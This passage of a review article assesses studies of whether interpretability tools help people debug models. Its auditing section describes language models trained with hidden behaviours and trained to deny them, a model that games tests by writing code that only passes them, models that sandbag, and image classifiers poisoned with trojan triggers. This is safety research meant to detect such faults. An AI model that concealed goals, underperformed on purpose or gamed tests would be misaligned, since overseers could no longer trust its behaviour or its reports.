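The researchers drew the oracle maps by rule, without using the network's internals, to find out how much a map could help if it revealed the answer. In the model-selection task, if a model had detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the photograph had no vehicle. Otherwise, the map highlighted some other object. When the two models agreed, the more confident model's map was brighter. Anyone who worked out these rules could use the maps to answer every question about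 a photograph correctly. In the blurring task, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle for a positive prediction and showed scattered random marks for a negative one, so people could tell which prediction the model had made but not whether blurring would change it.

The table shows the share of correct answers. Each p-value is for the comparison with the group that saw no maps.

| Maps shown | Model selection | p | Effect of blurring | p |
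|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | | 56.9% | |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 0.074 | 65.3% | 0.459 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 0.906 | 63.1% | 0.438 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 0.518 | 54.2% | 0.740 |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 0.010 | 63.3% | 0.398 |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 0.875 | 58.3% | 0.867 |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 0.249 | 68.1% | 0.171 |

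Im and colleagues made six comparisons, which made a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by six and required p to be below 0.0083. No result met that threshold, and the closest was a harmful effect.

### Maps that give the answer away

Im and colleagues showed some groups the maps only with the examples to avoid answer leakage, which happens when a map reveals the answer to a test question without explaining anything. In their extreme example, a map for a bird detector highlights the top half of the photograph whenever the model detects a bird, and the bottom half whenever it does not. People who see the maps during the test can predict the model's output perfectly but learn nothing about what the model looks for. The highlighted punctuation marks that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would leak the answer in the same way.

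Taking the maps away before the test prevents leakage, because people then have to answer from what they learned about the model. But it also makes the task less realistic, since developers can usually produce a heatmap for whichever case puzzles them instead of relying on what they remember from 32 others.

The timing of the SmoothGrad maps seems to have made a large difference in model selection. People who saw the maps only with the examples were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 48.9% for those who had them throughout. Im and colleagues did not test this difference directly. If all answers were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 17 to 45 points. But the two groups had only five and six people, and choosing the largest gap in the table after seeing the results exaggerates its importance.

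Maps could plausibly hurt during the test by drawing attention away from the examples, which were better evidence because they showed what each model had got right and wrong. Of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples, seven said they compared the questions with similar examples. Only one of the 18 who had maps throughout said so, and three of them described only reading the maps. The maps were also easy to misread. In the group that had SmoothGrad throughout, one participant wrote that model A treated more of the pixels as important, and another wrote that model B did.

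The oracle's 75.6% is disappointing for a map that revealed the answers to 12 of the 15 questions. Participants had to work out the rules, and their accounts of the maps varied widely. One concluded that a model was detecting "long horizontal smears". The oracle was meant to set an approximate upper limit on how much a saliency map can help, but it does so only for people who haven't been told the rules. Explaining them in a sentence might have raised the score considerably.

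### What 42 people can and cannot show

Im and colleagues accurately conclude that they found no evidence of significant improvement. The study was too small to detect anything except a very large effect, so this result is not evidence that the maps are useless.

In model selection, the 95% confidence interval is 67.8% ± 9.7 points for the group without maps and 75.6% ± 8.9 points for the group that had the oracle throughout. The margin for the difference between them is:

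√(9.7² + 8.9²) ≈ 13.2 points

The observed difference was 7.8 points, with an interval from about −5 to 21, so the oracle could have made people slightly worse or much better. To be significant, the observed difference had to be at least about 13 points at the ordinary threshold of 0.05, and about 18 at the corrected threshold. The true improvement would have had to be about 23 points for the study to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. The study would almost certainly have missed a benefit as small as the 5.6-point improvement in predictions from the heatmaps in the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues.

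Even these figures are optimistic. The margins match those calculated by treating each group's answers, usually 90, as independent, although each group had only about six people. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin for the difference would be about 20 points instead of 13. For an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point improvement, a study would need about 35 people in each group if answers were independent, and more than 80 with that correlation, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

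The participants also described the models in writing, which gives information that the scores don't. Im and colleagues report that explanations made these descriptions more accurate. In model selection, five of the 12 people who saw oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook cars and other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with one of the six who saw no maps and only three of the 24 who saw real heatmaps. The oracle-map and no-map groups are so small that the difference between them could easily be chance.

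In the blurring task, people who saw real heatmaps gave worse descriptions than people who saw none. The simplest pattern was that blurring did not change the model's answer when the model had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.002 on an exact test). Some people who saw Grad-CAM maps instead developed more elaborate theories, such as that the model struggled with vehicles seen at more than a 45-degree angle.

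The group without maps scored only 56.9% when predicting the model, although nearly all of its members described the pattern afterwards. Half of the test photographs contained no bus or train, so if the model classified those correctly, anyone who answered "no change" for them and guessed the rest would have scored about 75%. An experimenter who had collected only descriptions would have overestimated how well these people could predict the model.

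### Recommending or rejecting a faulty model

The car detector is an example of a planted fault. When researchers plant a fault, they know at least one thing that is wrong with the model and can check whether people notice it. They lack this knowledge for ordinary networks.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. Besides a sound model, they judged four faulty set-ups:

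- a model that had learned to rely on the background
- a model trained with some wrong labels
- a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to untrained weights
- a model faced with breeds that it had not learned

The median rating for the model without defects was 4 with plain gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the model with wrong training labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1, in the same order. Participants said they rejected this model mainly because its predictions were wrong, and they gave the same main reason for rejecting the reset model and the one with unfamiliar breeds. Someone who can recognise the breeds doesn't need a heatmap to see that a prediction is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely more on heatmaps in a subject they know less about.

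The model that relied on the background was a better test of the heatmaps. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But ratings varied more than for the other faults, and some participants still recommended the model. In a separate automatic test on a classifier of birds and dogs, most of 15 heatmap algorithms highlighted a planted background. The maps could therefore contain the evidence, but it did not reliably lead people to reject the model. The drop from 4 to 2 suggests that the maps had some effect, but the study compared three kinds of heatmap without a no-heatmap condition, so the size of that effect is unknown.

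A later study by three of the same researchers and Hal Abelson added the missing control group. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The fault being studied was reliance on a spurious signal, something that goes with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on such a signal and told the other group nothing.

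Participants again rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a class, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings:

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
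|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV was effective with one. They judge a method by whether people rejected the faulty model, and a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, is not a rejection. Debugging utility instead compares people who saw an explanation with people who did not, and the results look better by that measure. Without a warning, people rated the faulty model a point lower with any of the three explanations than with predictions alone, and the researchers marked these differences as statistically significant.

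Influential training images lowered the sound model's rating as much as the faulty model's, so they made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two models apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the faulty model's median, a modest benefit that may not be enough to stop a release. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how many people changed their minds.

Part of the difficulty is that a heatmap covers one image at a time, so no heatmap will highlight a hospital tag unless someone thinks to run an X-ray with the tag through the network. In automatic tests, the researchers also found that heatmaps tended to highlight a tag even when the network did not rely on it, so a developer looking for the tag could see it highlighted in a sound model. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the real signals best but was also the most prone to false alarms. Heatmaps are therefore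 better suited to checking a suspected problem than to discovering a new one, and even the check calls for a comparison with a network known to be sound.

The general conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score whether a method can detect spurious signals that are not known in advance, and argues that some explanations may detect them. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current tests may not carry over to real debugging, and calls for a shared collection of models with carefully designed faults.

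### Identifying an implanted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark of this kind using trojans. A trojan is a hidden rule, implanted by tampering with the training data, that makes a network give a particular wrong label whenever an image contains a trigger. The researchers implanted 12 in one image classifier. Some triggers were small pictures pasted onto the photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label any image "bullfrog". Some were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans. Others were everyday objects, such as a fork, which could make the classifier label a photograph "cicada".

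The study tested nine methods of synthesising images that push the network towards a chosen label, including several kinds of feature visualisation. Unlike heatmaps and exemplars, these methods don't require the developer to already have a photograph containing the trigger. Ten groups of 100 people took part. Nine groups each saw ten images per trojan from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Participants then picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

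With the best single method, people identified the right trigger 49% of the time. Nobody did the task without images, but the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random, so a label such as "cicada" gave no hint that the trigger was a fork. People without images would probably have scored close to 12.5%. If so, the best images added more than 35 percentage points, far more than the maps in the study by Im and colleagues seem to have added. The synthetic images had an advantage because they were made to expose whatever produces a given label, which is what participants had to find.

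Feature visualisations of inner neurons helped less than visualisations of the output neuron for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the inner neurons had little to do with the trojan. This matters for the studies in which people predicted what single units respond to, because a visualisation can make a unit easy to understand and still be of little use for finding a fault if the developer doesn't know which units are involved.

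No method worked in general for the style triggers. The group that saw images from all nine methods did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Each question was answered by 100 people, so the score for each trojan is fairly precise, but 12 trojans in one network are a small sample of the faults a network could have. Implanted triggers also tend to have an unusually strong effect on the output, so they may be easier to find than natural bugs.

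The multiple-choice format also made the task easier, because a developer with an unexplained failure does not have a list of eight possible causes. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that included a harder version of the task. The same network contained four more trojans with secret triggers, which contestants had to name using any method, knowing only that they were everyday objects. Two of the five entries found all four triggers, two found three, and one found only one.

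These results show that experts can sometimes diagnose a planted fault without a list of options, but they don't show how much the pictures helped. The contestants were mostly testing tools they had developed themselves, and the tools differed in more than their displays. Both entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, produced no pictures, only a list of words for concepts that affected the faulty network more than the clean one. Access to a clean network may have mattered more than how the tool presented its results, and a developer who suspects a fault in a new model may have no clean version to compare it with.

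The other successful entry also set a new record on the original 12 trojans, using an image generator trained to produce patches that trigger the wrong label. Across the two rounds, at least one method helped people find each pasted or everyday trigger, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

### Audits by teams and by an AI agent

Auditing experiments apply the planted-fault method to language models. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to discover it. This is closer to real work than a multiple-choice question, because auditors choose their own methods and form their own hypotheses. The setup also makes the contribution of any one tool hard to measure, because a team with interpretability tools may also have more access to the model or its training data, or more skilled auditors.

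*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Four teams are too few to attribute success to a tool. Suppose only one team had lacked a certain tool, and that team failed. If the tool made no difference and the researchers had picked the team without it at random, there would still be a one in four chance that they picked the team that failed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used a single team to look for models that deliberately underperform, so its experiment can't separate the effect of a tool from the team's skill either.

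Researchers can't repeat such an audit with the same team and the tools removed, because the team now knows the answer. A better design would give many teams the same data and model access, randomly assign the visualisation to some of them, and use a range of planted behaviours. That would require a lot of skilled people's time.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the cost by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or criticising specific laws that would regulate AI. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent always had the same chat access and received one additional tool at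 a time, and it ran 16 times for each combination of tool and model. The auditor's skill and access to data were therefore the same in every condition.

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to the model's internals. It used another language model to write many opening passages, which the audited model then continued as plain text. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model.

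SAE features did help in one case. For some of the models that criticised AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, because features related to government and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But with three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. In another case, the audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE tool showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. As with the heatmaps that highlighted a planted background, the evidence was available but did not lead to the right decision.

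The agent's results don't show how well people would do. It received a filtered list of features instead of a dashboard it could explore, and the researchers expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools. An engineer might have recognised the clue about programming problems or missed it too.

The benchmark shows how much a result can depend on how the fault is planted. The agent's average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone. Im and colleagues tested one pair of classifiers, and Casper and colleagues tested one network, so a different way of planting the fault could have changed which visualisations seemed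 to help.

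## What interviews and observation show about researchers' use

In an experiment like the one by Im and colleagues, researchers set the questions and count the right answers, so they can't see which questions developers would have asked by themselves or what led someone to a wrong answer. To learn that, researchers watch people work with a tool, often asking them to think aloud, and interview them afterwards. They then sort what people said into themes and count how many participants fit each one.

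These studies are usually small, which matters less for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. If a chart misleads one user in four, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight participants will misread it. But if six of the eight misread it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar users who would do so runs from about 35% to 97%. Most of these studies also lack a control group, so they can't show whether the tool caused the result, however many people take part.

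### Data scientists and planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each and identified six common problems that arise in ordinary work. They then built these problems into a task and watched 11 people with machine-learning experience attempt it.

Participants received 1994 US census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Six people used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate score for each input, such as age or education, so a chart can show exactly what each input contributes. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a more complicated model. Neither model was a neural network, but whether people can read the charts correctly matters for neural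 networks too.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into wide bands | 3 |
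| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would work on current data | 10 |
| Too few cases | A request to suggest improvements based on 20 errors | 8 |

The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion in the relevant answer counted as noticing the problem. Even so, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems on average. Most of the successes came from the last two rows, where the question hinted at the problem. Participants noticed the four problems hidden in the data 11 times out of a possible 44.

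The altered ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the model's predictions. The charts showed this spike accurately, so the failure was not one of faithfulness. One participant saw that being 38 had the largest positive effect on income, said "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result for age matched SHAP's, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test and the SHAP chart both depended on the same altered data, so their agreement didn't justify that confidence.

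Watching these people showed that they had seen the evidence and explained it away, whereas a test score would have shown only that they missed the problem. A larger or clearer spike might not have prevented this mistake.

Two participants had the opposite reaction and made little use of the tool. One complained that it offered a visualisation without an interpretation, and the other could not work out how SHAP calculated its values. The second also noticed that the charts had different axis ranges. Many others missed this and misjudged how much each input had contributed to a prediction. On average, participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

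### Reading the axes

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience to find out how common such misreadings were. They randomly assigned each person one of the two tools, with either real or manipulated charts. They made the manipulated charts by rearranging the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

Participants also described what the chart axes represented. The table shows how well they described the axis for the score, which measures how much an input contributes.

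| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one input | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Some of the people who repeated the title may have understood more than they bothered to write, since the survey took about 44 minutes. But around half of the participants showed no understanding, and many of them confused the score with the model's prediction or the correct label.

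People who saw manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content completely. But few people in any group said they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds considered the model ready for deployment, and the manipulation did not detectably change these ratings. It is unclear whether the charts encouraged people to judge the model ready, because every group in the survey saw charts and many people said they relied on intuition from past projects.

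People who felt they understood the charts tended to answer more factual questions about them correctly (r = 0.49), so their confidence was some guide to accuracy, unlike in the comparison of six vision models by Colin and colleagues. Those with more machine-learning experience also read the charts better and were more cautious about deployment. However, experience correlated only weakly with lower confidence in the model (−0.27, or about 7% of the variation), and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

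GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did. But the two tools explained different models, and one of the researchers, Rich Caruana, had co-written earlier work on GAMs. Over-trust occurred with both tools, so it is harder to attribute to either one.

### From inspecting a component to changing it

People who can only look at a chart have no way to check their reading of it against the model. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers such a check. Participants debugged CLIP, the model that relates images to text, with a web tool called SemanticLens. For each prediction, the tool ranks SAE features by their contribution:

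contribution = activation × change in the model's score per unit change in activation

It also shows a short label and example images for each feature. Users can then adjust a feature with a slider, which sets a value m between −1 and 1:

new activation = old activation × (1 + m)

At −1 the feature is off, at 0 it is unchanged, and at 1 its activation doubles. In one example, CLIP gave an image a 53% probability of showing a nurse and 42% of showing a doctor. Turning off a feature labelled "woman" changed these to 5% and 85%.

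One of the two debugging tasks used images with misleading text on them, such as a banana labelled "zebra". The other concerned gender bias in job labels. In each task, participants studied the contributions and example images before receiving the slider.

All eight participants then changed a feature and checked what happened, and six of them stated a hypothesis beforehand. Before they had the slider, only two expressed strong trust in the explanations, based on how sensible and consistent they looked. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. One of them called this "a kind of verification of my hypothesis".

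Everyone received the slider second, so the study can't show that it caused this shift. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that by then participants had spent longer with the images and knew the tool better. The interviewers also introduced the slider only once a participant had begun to form hypotheses or had stopped making progress, when people would be ready to try something new anyway. Part of the shift also follows from the design, because participants couldn't test a hypothesis by changing a feature until they had the slider.

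In a randomised version, the researchers could give the slider to half of a larger group and let the other half study the contributions for the same amount of time. They could then compare how well each half diagnosed new failures. Reversing the order for some participants would be less useful, because they would remember what they had learned from changing features.

Participants corrected every error but did not always identify the cause. One person fixed the misleading-text errors after four attempts without identifying either the problem or the feature responsible. Another strengthened features for bananas and cities until CLIP gave the right labels. Strengthening a banana feature can make "banana" more likely whatever caused the mistake. The correct label was also on the screen, so people knew when to stop. The causes were easy to guess from the images, and one participant asked for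 a harder case that they could not have worked out by themselves.

Participants had a perfect success rate, but the interviews showed that only one understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another compared it to fine-tuning (training the model further). Even so, five participants raised doubts about their causal conclusions without being asked, such as whether changing one feature also affects others.

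Seven of the eight found the example images helpful, while four criticised the text labels as confusing. Automatic scores for SAE features usually rate these labels.

### Questions that the display could not answer

Even people who read a display correctly may find it lacks the information they need. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched five doctoral students use SAEfarer, a tool for studying text classifiers. All five did research related to interpretability or explainability and were familiar with sparse autoencoders. After a tutorial and some practice, they spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology.

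SAEfarer ranks features by how they relate to the model's predictions and errors. For example, a user can list the features most associated with science articles that the model wrongly labels as business. Each feature has a page with snippets of text that activate it, a table of the model's right and wrong predictions on those articles, and a box for testing new text.

Participants found the rankings helpful, and used them to find features on which the model often made mistakes. But they couldn't always tell what had gone wrong. In some snippets, the model's supposed mistake looked reasonable, so the dataset label might have been wrong instead. Participants needed the whole article to decide, but the tool showed only a few words around the strongest activation.

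The same limit made it hard to test an idea about what a feature meant. A feature's activation on one word can depend on text outside the snippet, so copying the snippet into the test box could produce a different activation. If a prediction failed, the user would not know whether they had misunderstood the feature or left out the context that made it fire.

The rankings also show only correlation, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. SAEfarer, unlike SemanticLens, doesn't let users change a feature to test whether the model relies on it. The students gave SAEfarer an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good", but nobody checked whether their conclusions about the model were right.

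People without technical training had more trouble knowing what a result meant. Before building a tool called PatchLens, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens, a technique that translates a language model's internal state at each layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. A heatmap shows the results for every layer and every position in the text.

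Nine of the ten students who finished the exercise found something potentially interesting. One gave the model a list of gendered pairs, such as "king: queen", that ended with "pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly in several of the middle layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This could reflect a stereotype, but the student was unsure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends" from it. Doing so would take many similar prompts and a comparison with other jobs. Another student generated more prompts but ended up with too many graphs to read.

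Several students declined to give an opinion of interpretability techniques, or said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the workshop's staff. They also wanted to change the model's internal state, because they could not tell from the heatmap whether the model used the information shown. PatchLens lets people do this by dragging a state from one prompt to another. But if the output stays the same, beginners may suspect a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool, where a researcher would learn something about where the information isn't.

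The later evaluation of PatchLens compared it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built, in a randomised study of 61 non-experts. The results were inconclusive about which tool taught them more. PatchLens users were much more likely to write their own prompts (21 of 32, compared with 1 of 29). Each PatchLens activity suggested doing so, which may explain part of the difference.

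### What developers want to know

In all of these studies, participants used a tool that somebody had already chosen for them. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked what people need before proposing a tool. Training-data attribution explains a prediction by pointing to the training examples that influenced it. The standard score for one example is:

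influence = loss without the example − loss with the example

Loss measures how wrong the model is on a given case. Suppose the loss on a misclassified photograph is 2.0, and would have been 2.3 if one training photograph had been missing. The training photograph has an influence of 0.3, because it lowered the loss by that amount, though not by enough to correct the classification. Retraining a model once for every example takes too much computation, so most research in this area looks for faster ways to approximate the score.

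The researchers interviewed ten people who use or develop machine-learning systems in fields such as health care and telecommunications. None had heard of training-data attribution. Seven rarely or never used explanation tools, and those who used them mostly relied on ready-made software such as SHAP. Much of the developers' debugging involved looking for faults in the data, such as wrong labels or missing values, so training-data attribution could suit their work.

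In a later survey, 31 model developers imagined debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. For each mistake, they chose which information about the training data would be most useful. They could see the effect of removing examples, changing their labels or giving them more weight, and view between one and ten examples at a time.

Nobody chose to see a single example, which is the case most research addresses. In 64% of answers, people chose ten, the most the tool allowed, so some might have wanted more. They said a group of examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their explanation for it. Their preferences were split almost evenly among removing, relabelling and reweighting examples, and depended on what they thought had caused the mistake. For example, someone who suspects a wrong label wants to see the effect of changing it, while someone who suspects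 a lack of variety wants to add data.

Interviews and surveys can reveal this, but a timed experiment would probably miss it. An experiment that showed everyone the single most influential example might find no benefit, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that developers don't need information about training data. However, the survey recorded what people preferred and didn't test whether it helped them fix a model. Some participants chose the setting with the largest improvement in performance.

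People experienced with interpretability may still need help. Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, interviewed 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties, including formulating a problem and investigating it with colleagues. A follow-up with seven practitioners suggested that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching as they worked.

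### Whether adoption shows that a tool is useful

One could argue that researchers' own choices are better evidence than any of these studies. Interpretability researchers are experts with valuable time, and they choose which tools to use, so a tool they keep returning to presumably helps them. Regular use also covers months of real problems, while an experiment may cover an hour of artificial ones. This argument is somewhat convincing, especially for researchers who have tried the alternatives and can tell when a tool has misled them.

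The observations by Kaur and colleagues weaken the case for treating a tool's popularity as evidence that it works, because some participants took popularity as a reason to trust a tool. One used SHAP without fully understanding its values, reasoning that a popular tool must show them for a reason. Another thought that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". If many users reason this way, each new user adds to a tool's popularity without adding evidence that it works.

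People may also adopt a tool for reasons other than understanding a model. One developer interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues used explanations to win customers' support, and a plausible chart may do that as well as a faithful one. The reliance on ready-made software suggests that convenience matters too. Low adoption is likewise weak evidence that a tool is useless, since people may not have heard of it or may lack the skills to install it.

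Usage figures would therefore need to include a measure of benefit, such as how often the tool led to a correct diagnosis that a simpler method missed. Researchers' own accounts could help identify such cases. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes interviews of 15 to 30 minutes with interpretability researchers and people in other fields about their projects, experiences and difficulties with these techniques. In such interviews, researchers can say when they turn to a visualisation and when they give up on it. Someone would have to check their conclusions independently to learn whether the visualisation improved them.

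Much of the available evidence also comes from people testing their own tools, who have a stake in the results. This is true of the studies of SemanticLens, SAEfarer and PatchLens. It is also true of *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which helps experts find out why automatic explanations of SAE features fail and was tested in a case study with three experts and 16,384 features. The features have no known correct explanations, so the system relies on agreement among several language models and automatic scores, and the experts' diagnoses are equally hard to check.

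When tool makers evaluate their own tools, they choose the tasks, the training and the comparison, and participants may be reluctant to criticise a tool in front of the person who built it. The results still have some value. Lincroft and colleagues reported that their comparison was inconclusive, and Labarta and colleagues warned that their perfect success rate would probably not carry over to harder problems. Criticism in these studies is easier to believe than praise, because the researchers had no reason to invent it. A favourable result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it on failures the tool makers had not chosen.

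### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard than adoption. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, such as which training data to remove or whether to release a model. They count only decisions that "would not have been taken otherwise", a condition that requires a control group to test.

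Interpretability work can be judged by how precisely it specifies an action and how well someone has tested that the action helps. By this standard, the SemanticLens study has a concrete action but limited testing, because participants changed CLIP's answers on four easy cases and never had to decide what to do with the model. SAEfarer's pilot is weaker on both criteria, since its users explored a classifier without having to fix it.

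Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". A method should have to beat simpler alternatives, such as rewriting a prompt or training the model further. For a visualisation meant to help developers, the equivalent test would be to compare its users with a group that spends the same time reading the model's errors without it.

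Critics of the standard include David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, who defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and don't ask every study to lead to immediate action. Their standard suits tools presented as debugging aids better than it suits early attempts to understand how a network works.

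Researchers can also correct a model's mistakes without understanding them well. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a language model that browses websites and sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist. They found a direction in its activations that predicts these mistakes, and shifting the activations along it corrected 85% of them while disrupting 7% of valid actions. Yet they could only partly explain why the mistakes happened, and much of the effect disappeared after a small change to how the prompt listed the available actions. They found no interpretable features in existing SAEs that accounted for the mistakes. An engineer could use this correction without looking at a visualisation, so an improved model doesn't by itself show that a visualisation helped.
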